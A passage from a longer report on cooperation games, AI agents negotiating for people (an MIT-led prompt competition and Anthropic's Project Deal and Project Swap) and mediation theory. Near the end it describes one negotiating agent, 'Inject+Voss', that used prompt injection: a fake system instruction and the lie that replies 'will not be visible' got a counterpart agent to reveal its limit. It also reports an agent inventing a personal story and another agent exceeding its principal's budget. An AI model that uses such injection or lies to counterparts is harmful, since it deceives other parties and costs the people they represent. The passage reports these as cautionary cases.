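In the two cases where full cooperation is impossible, the richer player is better off alone than with full cooperation, so no threat to end cooperation can work. That player might still contribute part of its endowment. Inequality can help when one player is more productive, because giving that player more to invest makes the fund larger and the less productive player more dependent on it. With a 30% chance of another round, the two players could sustain full cooperation if the more productive one had an endowment of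 75 and the other had 25, but not if their endowments were equal.

Hauser and his co-authors concluded that extreme inequality prevents cooperation, but that some inequality in endowments can be necessary for it when players differ in productivity. In their experiment with people, total earnings were highest when the more productive player had the larger endowment. When the less productive player had it, cooperation quickly broke down. This result concerns efficiency and does not show that the more productive player deserves the larger endowment.

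### Tournaments with AI agents

Early experiments with language models produced conflicting results. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were at least as cooperative as a typical person in 100-round games, while GPT-4 never cooperated again after its opponent defected once.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in seven tournaments with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. In six of them, two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten classic strategies made up a population of 24. After each of the first four phases, strategies with above-average payoffs gained copies at the expense of the others. The researchers also varied the chance that a match would end after each round. The older models were Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newer ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o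 mini:

| | Gemini's cooperation rate | GPT's cooperation rate | Gemini copies at the end | GPT copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% chance of ending | 63% | 81% | 2 | 2 |
| Older models, 25% | 47% | 80% | 2 | 2 |
| Newer models, 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| Newer models, 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| Newer models, 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |
| Newer models, 10%, with a random player added in each phase | 84% | 87% | 3 | 2 |

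When each round has a 75% chance of being the last, the chance of another round is 25%, well below the 50% that even grim trigger needs to sustain cooperation. Gemini defected almost every time and grew to more than two thirds of the population, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out after two phases. Their average payoffs per move were almost the same, at 2.21 for Gemini and 2.17 for GPT-4o mini. But GPT-4o mini's average comes only from phases when there were still plenty of cooperators, while Gemini's also includes later phases played mostly against defectors.

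The seventh tournament had four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, a random player and a program designed to infer its opponent's strategy. All three models cooperated more than 92% of the time. After being exploited, Claude cooperated again in 63% of cases, GPT in 47% and Gemini in 9%. Gemini finished with six copies, Claude with five and GPT with three. The researchers ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two copies means little. The gap in the 75% tournament is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

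*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) tested models against 240 classic strategies in games that either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. It reports that the models did as well as or better than the best classic strategies, partly because they won more matches. Counting wins is a questionable way to measure success in this game, because tit-for-tat can't win a match. The study also compared how models and ten people adapted to an opponent that changed strategy halfway through. The introduction says people adapted faster, but the results table shows that people took 5.4 rounds to recover and the best model took 3.7.

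*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) reports a much larger comparison, of 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the cooperation games, which include versions of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models performed much more alike in games of coordination and strategic depth.

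Most of the games had a known length of ten rounds. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and never in the last. Claude Opus 4.6 started at almost 100% and still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, compared with 10–20% for people in similar experiments. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may simply not reason backwards from the last round. Habitual reciprocity would produce a similar figure. If about 60% of its opponents had cooperated in the round before, Claude would cooperate 57% of the time in the last round just by responding to cooperation and defection as it did over the whole game.

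Affonso's ranking combines two kinds of test. The 16 mostly cheaper models played each other and fixed strategies, while the nine frontier models played only fixed strategies, with one trial of each pairing. The reported decline in cooperation between generations of OpenAI models, from 50.3% to 1.5%, compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano. The larger and more recent GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so model size may account for much of the drop. Still, predicting from the earlier tournaments that OpenAI's small models would cooperate too readily would have been badly wrong for GPT-5 Nano.

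### Strategies that AI models write

A model can also write a complete strategy in advance instead of choosing each move. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used this approach with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under each of three prompting styles, every model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into code. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds, and their payoffs determined which attitude spread through a simulated population of 12 agents. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of flipping by mistake.

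The following table gives the share of simulations in which aggressive agents took over the whole population. The ranges cover the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and "expected by chance" means that payoffs make no difference:

| Starting population | Expected by chance | Without mistakes | With mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

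Without mistakes, aggressive agents did worse than chance in every combination, even when they started as the majority. They had the same weakness as extortion strategies. With direct prompts, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies scored 1.0 to 1.1 per round against any opponent, while its cooperative strategies scored 3 against each other. Mistakes helped aggressive agents in every combination, just as they would disrupt cooperation between two tit-for-tat players.

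Zúñiga Bolívar interprets the results from games without mistakes as a cooperative bias in the models, in line with Willis and colleagues' earlier study of ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the models wrote cooperative strategies because the prompts asked for them. Good reciprocal strategies tend to win long games without mistakes whoever writes them, so the results are better evidence of the strategies' quality than of a model's willingness to cooperate. Each combination also had only one set of 75 strategies, and another set from the same model might have done better or worse. In a later study with hundreds of agents that copied successful strategies, Willis and colleagues found that newer models led to worse outcomes for the group.

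### Reasoning or recall

Models' training data almost certainly includes accounts of Axelrod's tournaments, so a model that plays tit-for-tat may have inferred why the strategy helps, or it may only be reproducing a famous answer.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that their models reasoned, because no literature could have covered how to play against the other models in the tournament, and the best strategy changed with the chance of the game ending. The models also wrote a short explanation before each move, almost 32,000 in all. In the sample from the 75% tournament, 146 of Gemini's 148 explanations mentioned how long the game might last, and Gemini cooperated in only one of those 146 cases.

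Gemini's change from 85% to 2% cooperation shows that it didn't replay one fixed strategy, but it could still have recalled a more general lesson, since textbooks also say that players should defect when another round is unlikely. The reason a model states before a move also may not be the cause of that move. Researchers could test this by altering the stated reason before the model chooses and checking whether the choice changes.

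Other evidence suggests that language models do not always adapt to the conditions of the game or to their opponent. GPT-4o mini sometimes mentioned the 75% chance that the game would end but still cooperated to build trust for later rounds. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models used strategies such as tit-for-tat but barely responded to changes in the chance of another round or in the reward for cooperation. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that reasoning models did well when the best move was obvious but struggled to infer an opponent's strategy and adapt to it.

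Another approach is to disguise the game. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with pairs of arbitrary letters, although a model could still recognise the game from its payoffs. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) left out the game's name and familiar story, and all five small open models it tested cooperated at different rates from people. This shows that the models were poor substitutes for human players, but it doesn't show whether they recognised the game.

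Zúñiga Bolívar's comparison is more informative because it tested the same models with both a prompt in the language of game theory and one that presented the game as something like a trade negotiation. In the balanced population without mistakes, the negotiation prompt made aggressive takeovers more common with all four models, most of all with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where they rose from 2% to 24%. Cooperative agents still won more often than aggressive ones in each case. The success of the cooperative strategies therefore did not depend entirely on familiar wording, but the models had to translate their strategies from the negotiation prompt back into prisoner's dilemma terms before coding them.

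A model can also recognise its opponent's strategy and still respond badly. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes one case, from round 17 of a model's game against tit-for-tat. Early on, the model correctly suggested that its opponent might be playing tit-for-tat. It then focused on the possibility that the opponent was exploiting or punishing it, rejected its first guess and defected.

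### Reciprocity and forgiveness across players

These studies measured cooperation in different settings, but several of them allow a comparison of how players responded to their partner's last move:

| | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 100% | 33% |
| People in the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues | 81.1% | 22.0% |
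| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The figures for the models come from Affonso's games and may not hold outside them. Reciprocity is the most consistent trait of people, programs and language models that sustain cooperation, though the last two rows show that not all models reciprocate. *The Memory Curse* (2026) names Llama 3.3 70B as one of its most consistent cooperators and reports that models of this kind used cooperative moves as signals to repair trust.

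Forgiveness varies more. The people in the experiment forgave about as often as a generous program, while the reciprocating models in Affonso's study rarely forgave. Two players who always return cooperation but forgive only 4.5% of defections would need 22 rounds on average to start cooperating again after a single mistake, more than twice the length of most of Affonso's games. If they forgave 22% of defections, as the people did, they would need between four and five rounds.

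Successful players also tend to accept payoffs equal to or slightly lower than their partners'. Tit-for-tat and the generous strategies do this by design, and the generous programs earned more from the students than the extortioners did. This works only if enough partners reciprocate and the game is likely to continue. When the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini's generosity made it easy to exploit. Before choosing a strategy for an AI agent, a principal would therefore need to know how long the relationship is likely to last, how often messages or moves go wrong, and roughly how the other side responds to defection. Players in these games have to infer that response from past moves, unless they are among the programs that can read each other's code.

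## What happens when AI agents negotiate for people?

People who want an AI agent to negotiate for them have to choose a model and tell it how to behave. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026) describes a competition in which agents with different prompts negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. The competition was inspired by Axelrod's tournaments. Anyone who can describe a negotiating style can write a prompt, whereas Axelrod's entrants wrote complete programs.

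### Warmth and dominance

The 278 participants came from more than 40 countries. They practised by running their own agents against each other in the sale of a used lamp, then submitted agents for a new scenario, the sale of a used table. After getting feedback, they had five days to practise further and revise their prompts for the final round, which covered a chair sale, a rental contract and an employment contract. Each agent negotiated with every other agent twice.

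In the chair sale, the agents could only divide a fixed surplus. The two contracts covered several issues, so agents could also increase the surplus by trading concessions. For example, if a tenant cares most about the moving date and a landlord about the length of the lease, both gain when the landlord accepts the tenant's date and the tenant accepts the landlord's lease length.

The researchers scored agents on how much they got for themselves, how much the two sides gained together, what impression they left on the other side, and how few turns they took. AI agents also supplied the impression ratings. In a separate check, such ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.576, accounting for about a third of the variation in the human ratings.

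The researchers measured style by having GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs, while dominance meant being firm and pushing for one's own needs. A prompt could score high on both. One researcher independently rated some of the prompts to check the scores.

Across all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal, warmer agents gained more for themselves, created more surplus and left a better impression. More dominant agents got more of the surplus in the sales, but dominance had no significant effect on the other outcomes.

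In the contract negotiations that ended in agreement, however, warmer agents scored fewer points for themselves, and warmth no longer affected the surplus. Dominant agents got better terms. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that warm agents did well overall because they avoided impasses, while dominant agents lost part of their advantage by causing them.

Failed negotiations can cancel out the gains from tougher bargaining. If an ordinary agent always makes a deal and gets half the surplus, a tougher agent that gets 60% of the surplus in each deal does better on average only if it makes a deal more than 83% of the time (0.5 / 0.6). At 83%, the person it represents is no better off, but the other side's average share has fallen from 50% to 33%.

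One entry, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it gained little because of its many impasses, according to an MIT press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026). The release says the other agents would not tolerate its tactics, but they may also have left because it never offered an acceptable price. The number of impasses cannot show which reason mattered more.

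Another entry, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all, but also to use everything it learned from listening to get as much as possible out of the deal. It did well on reaching deals, its own share, the surplus and the other side's impression of it. The researchers found no significant interaction between warmth and dominance, so the two traits seem to have helped separately.

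In the transcripts, warmer agents asked more questions, expressed more gratitude and used more positive language. All three were associated with reaching deals, which may explain how warmth worked. Dominant agents had longer conversations, which were associated with impasse. The length may not have caused the impasses, though, because an agent that refuses to compromise tends to both prolong the conversation and prevent a deal.

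Aggressive proposals can work well when a negotiator can make another proposal after a rejection, because they lose much less than they would if the other party walked out. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and several statistical programs in games with several players. The statistical programs gained the most by making aggressive proposals, which the other players often rejected. As groups, people and language models did about equally well, but the language models traded more conservatively.

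### Would the same prompts work with other models?

The participants chose how warm to make their agents, so the competition doesn't establish that warmth caused the results associated with it. Participants who wrote warmer prompts may also have written them more carefully. Researchers could test the effect of warmth by changing only the tone of a prompt and keeping the price limits and tactics the same.

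*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that agents made fewer deals when the buyer started with a negative view of the seller, which fits the competition's results. It also found that most models, especially Google's Gemini models, made more deals with models from their own series. A prompt that an entrant refined against one series might therefore do worse against another. Buyers did worse against a monopolist whichever model they used, whereas the agents in the house sale largely ignored leverage.

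The competition used models from 2025 or earlier, and behaviour can differ greatly between models, as it did in the cooperation games where GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated. Warmth helped mainly by preventing impasses, so it would help less with newer models that almost always reach a deal. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, for example, agents lost far more from delays than from failing to agree.

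Some successful tactics did not depend on tone. The overall winner, "NegoMate", had instructions to work through its objectives, the importance of each issue and its walkaway point before every negotiation. People can prepare this way too, but few would do it as thoroughly in each of nearly 400 negotiations.

### Opus against Haiku

In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up a marketplace for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

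Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants did not know what differed between the versions. They later exchanged the actual goods based on the results of one all-Opus market, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

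The following table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the model made no difference:

| | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
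| Price paid when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price differences are large for goods that sold for $20.05 on average. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The price effects were estimated by comparing sales of the same item across the four markets, but the agents chose which deals to make. Anthropic acknowledges that this could exaggerate Opus's advantage if Opus was better at finding promising deals. The extra deals Opus agents made may also have come partly at other participants' expense. The all-Opus market used for the real exchange had 186 deals, compared with an average of 199 in the other three, so there is no obvious sign that more Opus agents led to more deals overall.

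Participants did not clearly notice which model had represented them. Before learning which market was real, they ranked their results from all four. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 preferred their Haiku result. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so a survey this small could easily have missed a real preference.

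The loss was also easy to overlook. Participants made about five deals each in the real market. If a weaker agent cost someone about $2.50 per deal, the total would be less than $14, spread over goods with no obvious market price. Participants saw what each of the four agents had achieved, but a seller in an ordinary market would see only the $38 for the bike, not the $65.

Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those by Haiku agents 4.06, both close to the midpoint of 4. Haiku agents got worse prices as both buyers and sellers. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 unfair to the seller, ratings that Haiku's purchases were unfair to the buyer and its sales unfair to the seller could have cancelled out in the average.

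### Does the model matter more than the instructions?

Some participants in Project Deal wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others told theirs to negotiate hard. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no significant benefit from aggressive instructions for buyers or sellers.

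The instructions may still have had an effect. Anthropic estimates that aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more (p = 0.778), but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about $3 less to $4 more. That range includes a saving as large as the one from having Opus. The MIT-led competition had far more negotiations and could detect much smaller effects. Anthropic also notes that its result is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

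Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel, provides better evidence. Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Afterwards, the company re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

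This finding is compatible with the results on warmth. The competition compared prompts, so it could show that style matters but not that it matters more than the choice of model. Project Swap's comparison also depends on which models and instructions the researchers tried. The choice of model will look more important than the instructions if the models differ a lot and the instructions differ little.

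### What an agent doesn't know about its principal

Participants in Project Swap also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared each person's ranking with the one their agent had inferred from the conversation. The agents put 61% of pairs of books in the right order. Guessing would get 50% right, although Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for a five-minute chat.

Suppose an agent swaps one of these books for another whenever it ranks the other one higher. For a typical pair of books, 39% of these swaps will leave the agent's principal with a less preferred book, even if the agent bargains well.

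The company concludes that the market fell short mostly because agents knew too little about the participants, not because they traded badly. A better negotiator can't fully make up for this, since it may only be more successful at getting the wrong book. A participant might therefore gain more from a longer interview than from a better model, although a better model might also ask better questions.

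In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had inferred his taste but not that he had no use for a second one.

### How far to trust studies of a company's own staff

Both marketplaces involved real people and goods, and Project Deal assigned models at random, so its comparison of Opus and Haiku is fairly convincing within that market. It is less clear how well the comparison applies elsewhere. The participants were volunteers who worked for an AI company and were presumably more comfortable with Claude than most people. They traded with colleagues, so they had little reason to cheat and some reason to be nice. Anthropic also says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

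The company also sells the models it compared, so it has a commercial interest in showing that a better one is worth paying for. It did publish findings that do not help that case, such as the lack of a clear difference in satisfaction. It used Claude to decide which participants had asked for aggressive tactics, and mistakes in that classification could have hidden a real effect.

A comparison of models from several developers would avoid some of these problems. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports on a Yale study of which of five leading models does best, but doesn't name the models or the winner. The original study is probably *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), which has the same number of models and negotiations. It tested DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3, all with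 the same prompt template and tools. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for 25 pairings averaging 600 negotiations each.

This design can show whether a model is good at buying, good at selling, or only does well against weak opponents. However, the notice includes no results to compare with Project Deal's price gap, and any ranking would apply to models from 2025.

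Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* found that in simulated retail negotiations, buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2% more than when both agents were equally capable. In Project Deal, the disadvantage for Haiku buyers was about 12% of the average price. The gap may be smaller in retail because goods have a list price to guide both sides, whereas an old folding bike has no standard price. Model size is an imperfect guide to which agent is stronger. The MERIT study found that larger Gemini models tended to do better, but found no such pattern across all the models it tested.

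### Bad deals and missed deals

Even a strong agent can fail the person it represents. Stanford HAI describes a simulated buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. The buyer's agent negotiated the price down from about $1,000 but agreed to pay $900, $400 over budget. It may have compared the offer with the seller's starting price instead of the buyer's limit.

An agent may also make things up. In Project Deal, one agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog claimed to have been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. This false claim did no harm, but the other side might rely on one about, for example, the condition of a bike.

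An agent can also fail its principal by revealing too much. One high-scoring agent in the MIT-led competition, "Inject+Voss", used *prompt injection*, which hides instructions to a model in text that it reads. The agent sent its counterpart what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, ranging from its opening offer to its best and final one. It added that the answers "will not be visible to me, so be as honest as possible". This lie was more profitable than the misleading claims about price limits in the grocery negotiations because it got the other agent to reveal its own limit.

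A principal can reduce this risk by not telling the agent the true limit. The seller of the machine, who would accept 40, could tell the agent to accept no less than 55. Then the agent can't reveal the 40, but it will also turn down a buyer who offers 50.

Mistakes like the snowboard and the iPhone are visible afterwards, but it is much harder to notice that an agent conceded too much. Suppose it sells the machine for 55. The seller got three quarters of the surplus if the buyer would have paid at most 60, but only a quarter if the buyer would have paid up to 100. The seller sees a gain of 15 either way. An impasse is just as hard for the seller to judge.

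Cosentino and colleagues could spot needless concessions in their car-sale experiment because they had set both sides' preferences. A firm could test its agent the same way, with invented buyers whose limits it knows. The test would show how often the agent reaches a deal and how much of the surplus it gets, although real buyers may behave differently.

An agent that does worse than its principal would have done may still be worth using. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, describes the choice to use one as a trade-off between the quality of decisions and the effort saved. Many people would accept getting $14 less over five deals if an agent saved them three hours of haggling. In Project Deal, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. But according to the chapter, the result of the trade-off depends on the agent's capability and on the task.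 Principals who never see the missed deals will also tend to underestimate what they lose by delegating.

Some people may not have to accept a worse result. *PieArena* (2026) tested agents on business-school negotiation cases and collected 167 sessions between people at an elite business school for comparison. According to its title, the best agents perform at the level of MBA students. But these cases give each side explicit constraints and exact values, so an agent doesn't have to work out what its principal wants, which was the main difficulty in Project Swap.

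It is also unclear who has to bear the loss when an agent makes a bad deal. *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, an article on the legal questions raised by Project Deal, says that in most jurisdictions this would depend partly on whether the principal had authorised that particular deal. The man with two snowboards had authorised his agent to shop for him, but arguably not to buy something he already had. If an agent causes a loss through a bad bargain, an invented detail or prompt injection, the person who wrote the instructions, the organisation that deployed the agent and the developer of the model could each be responsible.

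### AI agents in procurement

Large companies already use AI agents for some of their purchasing. Vaccaro and colleagues cite Walmart, which uses an automated platform to negotiate supplier contracts that are too numerous for its staff to handle individually. The MIT press release also names Maersk and Vodafone. The PYMNTS trade press article *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that the resulting contracts are binding and that companies are still working out how much authority to give the software.

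These accounts come from researchers and journalists rather than the companies that sell the software, but they are mainly evidence that the practice exists. The PYMNTS article gives the same three examples as the MIT release and uses the release to describe the competition. Neither the release nor the competition's results show whether Walmart's suppliers get better or worse terms from software than from a human buyer.

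Procurement also differs from most of the experiments in this section because a retailer and a supplier usually expect to deal with each other again. The retailer therefore has a reason to leave the supplier satisfied, so the competition's measure of the impression an agent leaves is more relevant here than in the sale of a used chair. But a retailer as large as Walmart can often replace a supplier more easily than the supplier can replace Walmart, and the supplier may have no agent of its own.

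### How hard should an agent press a weaker side?

Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms on how they defend a client without crushing the other side, before it sends its own agents into such negotiations. The comparison with lawyers supports pressing fairly hard. A lawyer who secretly settled for less out of sympathy for the other side would betray the client, and an AI agent that quietly held back would likewise betray the person it represents.

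But the comparison with a lawyer is weaker when one company's models represent both sides, since a lawyer would normally not represent both parties to a dispute. In Project Deal, every extra dollar that an Opus seller got from a Haiku buyer came from another Claude user. The developer's customers as a group gain nothing from harder bargaining over a price, and they lose whenever it causes an impasse.

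The weaker side also has less protection than in a negotiation between people. A responder in the ultimatum game can see a low offer and refuse it. In Project Deal, the agents accepted offers without asking their principals, who therefore had no chance to refuse a bad deal beforehand. The survey also found no clear sign that people represented by Haiku realised they had done worse, and someone who doesn't notice a bad deal won't know to avoid the other party next time.

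A developer could restrict an agent's tactics instead of its prices. The agent could ask for a high price and refuse to lower it, but it could not lie, make threats or use prompt injection. This rule would have stopped "Inject+Voss" without requiring an agent to be generous with its principal's surplus. It would not have changed the price of the folding bike, because Opus seems to have got $65 through ordinary bargaining.

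The case is harder when the other agent is clearly making a mistake. Suppose a phone is worth $600 to its seller and $500 to the buyer, and the buyer's agent offers $900. If the seller accepts, the seller gains $300 and the buyer loses $400, which leaves the two $100 worse off overall. The usual justification for letting each side press as hard as it likes is that agreement between competent parties is a sign that both gain. That justification fails if an agent can agree to something its principal would have refused. A seller's agent that asked the buyer's agent to confirm its budget before closing would sometimes lose a profitable sale, but it would be less likely to face a dispute over whether the buyer had authorised the purchase.

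## Can a mediator settle what the parties cannot?

An agent that asks the other side to confirm its budget has to trust the answer, even though the other side may have a reason to lie. Both sides may be more honest with a *mediator*, a third party that recommends terms but cannot enforce them. An *arbitrator*, by contrast, makes decisions that bind both sides once they have agreed to arbitration. A mediator can use money or an army to change the outcome of a dispute, but it can also help without either, even though it starts out knowing less than the parties do. One reason, which goes back to Roger Myerson, is that it can hear each side in private and then recommend terms that reveal only some of what it heard.

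### Why weak parties claim to be strong

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) analyses a dispute between two parties, each of which may be strong or weak and knows only its own strength. Suppose they dispute something worth 100, and each has an even chance of being strong. A fight would destroy 30, leaving 70. Two equally matched parties would get 35 each on average, while a strong party facing a weak one would get all 70.

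Splitting the 100 evenly does not work because a strong party that knows nothing about its opponent expects 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 35 = 52.5 from a fight, so it refuses 50.

The parties could first tell each other how strong they are. If everyone were honest, equals could split the 100 evenly, and a strong party could take 70 from a weak one, which would accept 30 to avoid getting nothing. But a weak party that admitted its weakness would then get 50 against a weak opponent or 30 against a strong one, an average of 40. If it claimed to be strong and was believed, it would get 70 or 50, an average of 60.

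Claiming strength must therefore carry a risk. Suppose that two parties that both claim to be strong settle with probability s, perhaps by a public lottery, and otherwise fight. A weak party that ends up fighting a strong one gets nothing, so honesty pays only if

40 ≥ 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50s

This requires s to be no more than 1/5. Pairs of strong parties must therefore fight at least 80% of the time, only to keep weak parties honest. Such pairs are a quarter of the total, so at least 20% of all disputes end in a fight.

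### What the mediator keeps back

A mediator can reduce this figure by meeting each side privately and following these rules:

| Private reports | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Both weak | 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | 70 for the strong party and 30 for the weak one (probability 5/8), or 50 each (3/8) |
| Both strong | 50 each (probability 1/2), or the mediator quits and they fight (1/2) |

A strong party that hears "50 each" can't tell what its opponent reported. Fighting would bring it 70 against a weak opponent but only 35 against a strong one. Given the mediator's rules, the opponent is weak with probability 3/7, so fighting would bring an average of 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50. The strong party would get the same by settling, so it has no reason to refuse.

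This concealment makes lying less tempting. An honest weak party now gets 37.5 on average against a strong opponent, up from 30, while a weak party that claims to be strong gets 62.5 on average against another weak one, down from 70. A smaller penalty then keeps weak parties honest, so two strong parties need to fight only half the time. Fights fall from 20% of disputes to 12.5%.

An arbitrator could simply impose a division of 62.5 to 37.5 whenever a strong party met a weak one. The strong party would reject those terms if it could, because it could win 70 by fighting. A mediator cannot impose them, but its mixture of 70 and 50 is worth the same 62.5 on average. Each party therefore has the same expected payoff and the same reason to be honest under both procedures. Hörner and colleagues prove that, throughout their model, the best mediator prevents as many fights as the best arbitrator.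 In this example, the results are:

| | Strong party's average | Weak party's average | Disputes settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting every time | 52.5 | 17.5 | 0% |
| Honest direct talks | 54 | 40 | 80% |
| Mediator | 52.5 | 43.75 | 87.5% |
| Arbitrator | 52.5 | 43.75 | 87.5% |

The weak parties get the whole benefit of replacing direct talks with mediation, and the strong ones do slightly worse.

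A mediator must be willing to let talks fail, because a weak party would risk much less by claiming strength if the mediator always kept looking for a settlement. Hörner and colleagues find that, in their model, the parties would not agree to arbitration if the arbitrator couldn't commit to letting talks fail. A mediator who can't make that commitment may do no better than direct talks.

With these losses from fighting, concealment also helps only if the chance that a party is strong is between 40% and about 57%. Above that range, even strong parties would accept 50 each without talks. Below it, a strong party offered 50 would fight because it would suspect that its opponent was weak, so the mediator can't use concealment and direct talks can work as well as mediation.

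Whether mediation helps also depends on what the parties are keeping secret. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay found that it has no advantage when each side's secret is its own cost of fighting. One side's costs do not change what the other would get from a fight, so hiding them would not make the other side more willing to settle.

Mediators often meet the parties separately, a practice known as shuttle diplomacy since Henry Kissinger's trips around the Middle East in the 1970s. According to figures that Hörner and colleagues cite, 46% of international crises between 1990 and 2001 had a mediator. But some of those mediators were powerful states with their own interests, so these cases are weak evidence about neutral mediators without power.

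### The mediator in the laboratory

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the theory on 144 people, mostly students, using the payoffs above. Each player had a 50% chance of being strong in half the sessions and a one-in-three chance in the rest. Players met a new random partner each round. They played 20 rounds of direct talks, in which they exchanged messages about their strength and then each demanded 30, 50 or 70 or walked out. In another 20 rounds, they reported to a computer that followed the rules that are best in theory, which stayed on a screen throughout. Players also took turns as mediators, with no set rules.

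| | Direct talks | Student mediator | Computer mediator | Computer mediator in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted it (half strong) | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Weak players who admitted it (a third strong) | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Disputes settled (half strong) | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| Disputes settled (a third strong) | 49% | 40% | 46% | 77.8% |

The computer made weak players much more honest, as the theory predicts, but it did not increase the number of settlements.

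When half the players were strong, one reason was that honest strong players rejected more than a third of the offers of 50. Under the theoretical rules, a strong player does equally well by accepting or fighting, so even a little dishonesty by weak players makes fighting the better choice. If one weak player in ten claimed to be strong, a strong player offered 50 would be slightly more likely to face a weak opponent, and a fight would be worth about 50.3. The strong player would gain 0.3 by refusing, while the fight would destroy 30. If every strong player refused 50, the share of disputes settled would fall from 87.5% to about 56%, even if every player reported their strength honestly.

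Casella and colleagues estimate that 93% of strong players in these sessions came within 5% of their best possible payoff. Small individual mistakes were therefore enough to undo the benefit of mediation.

However, concealment can't fully explain this. When a third of the players were strong, the computer's rules revealed each side's report to the other, yet settlements still fell far short of the prediction. Many weak players still claimed to be strong, so the computer had to quit more often. Some strong players also claimed to be weak and then rejected the terms offered, which didn't lower their average payoff but caused more fights.
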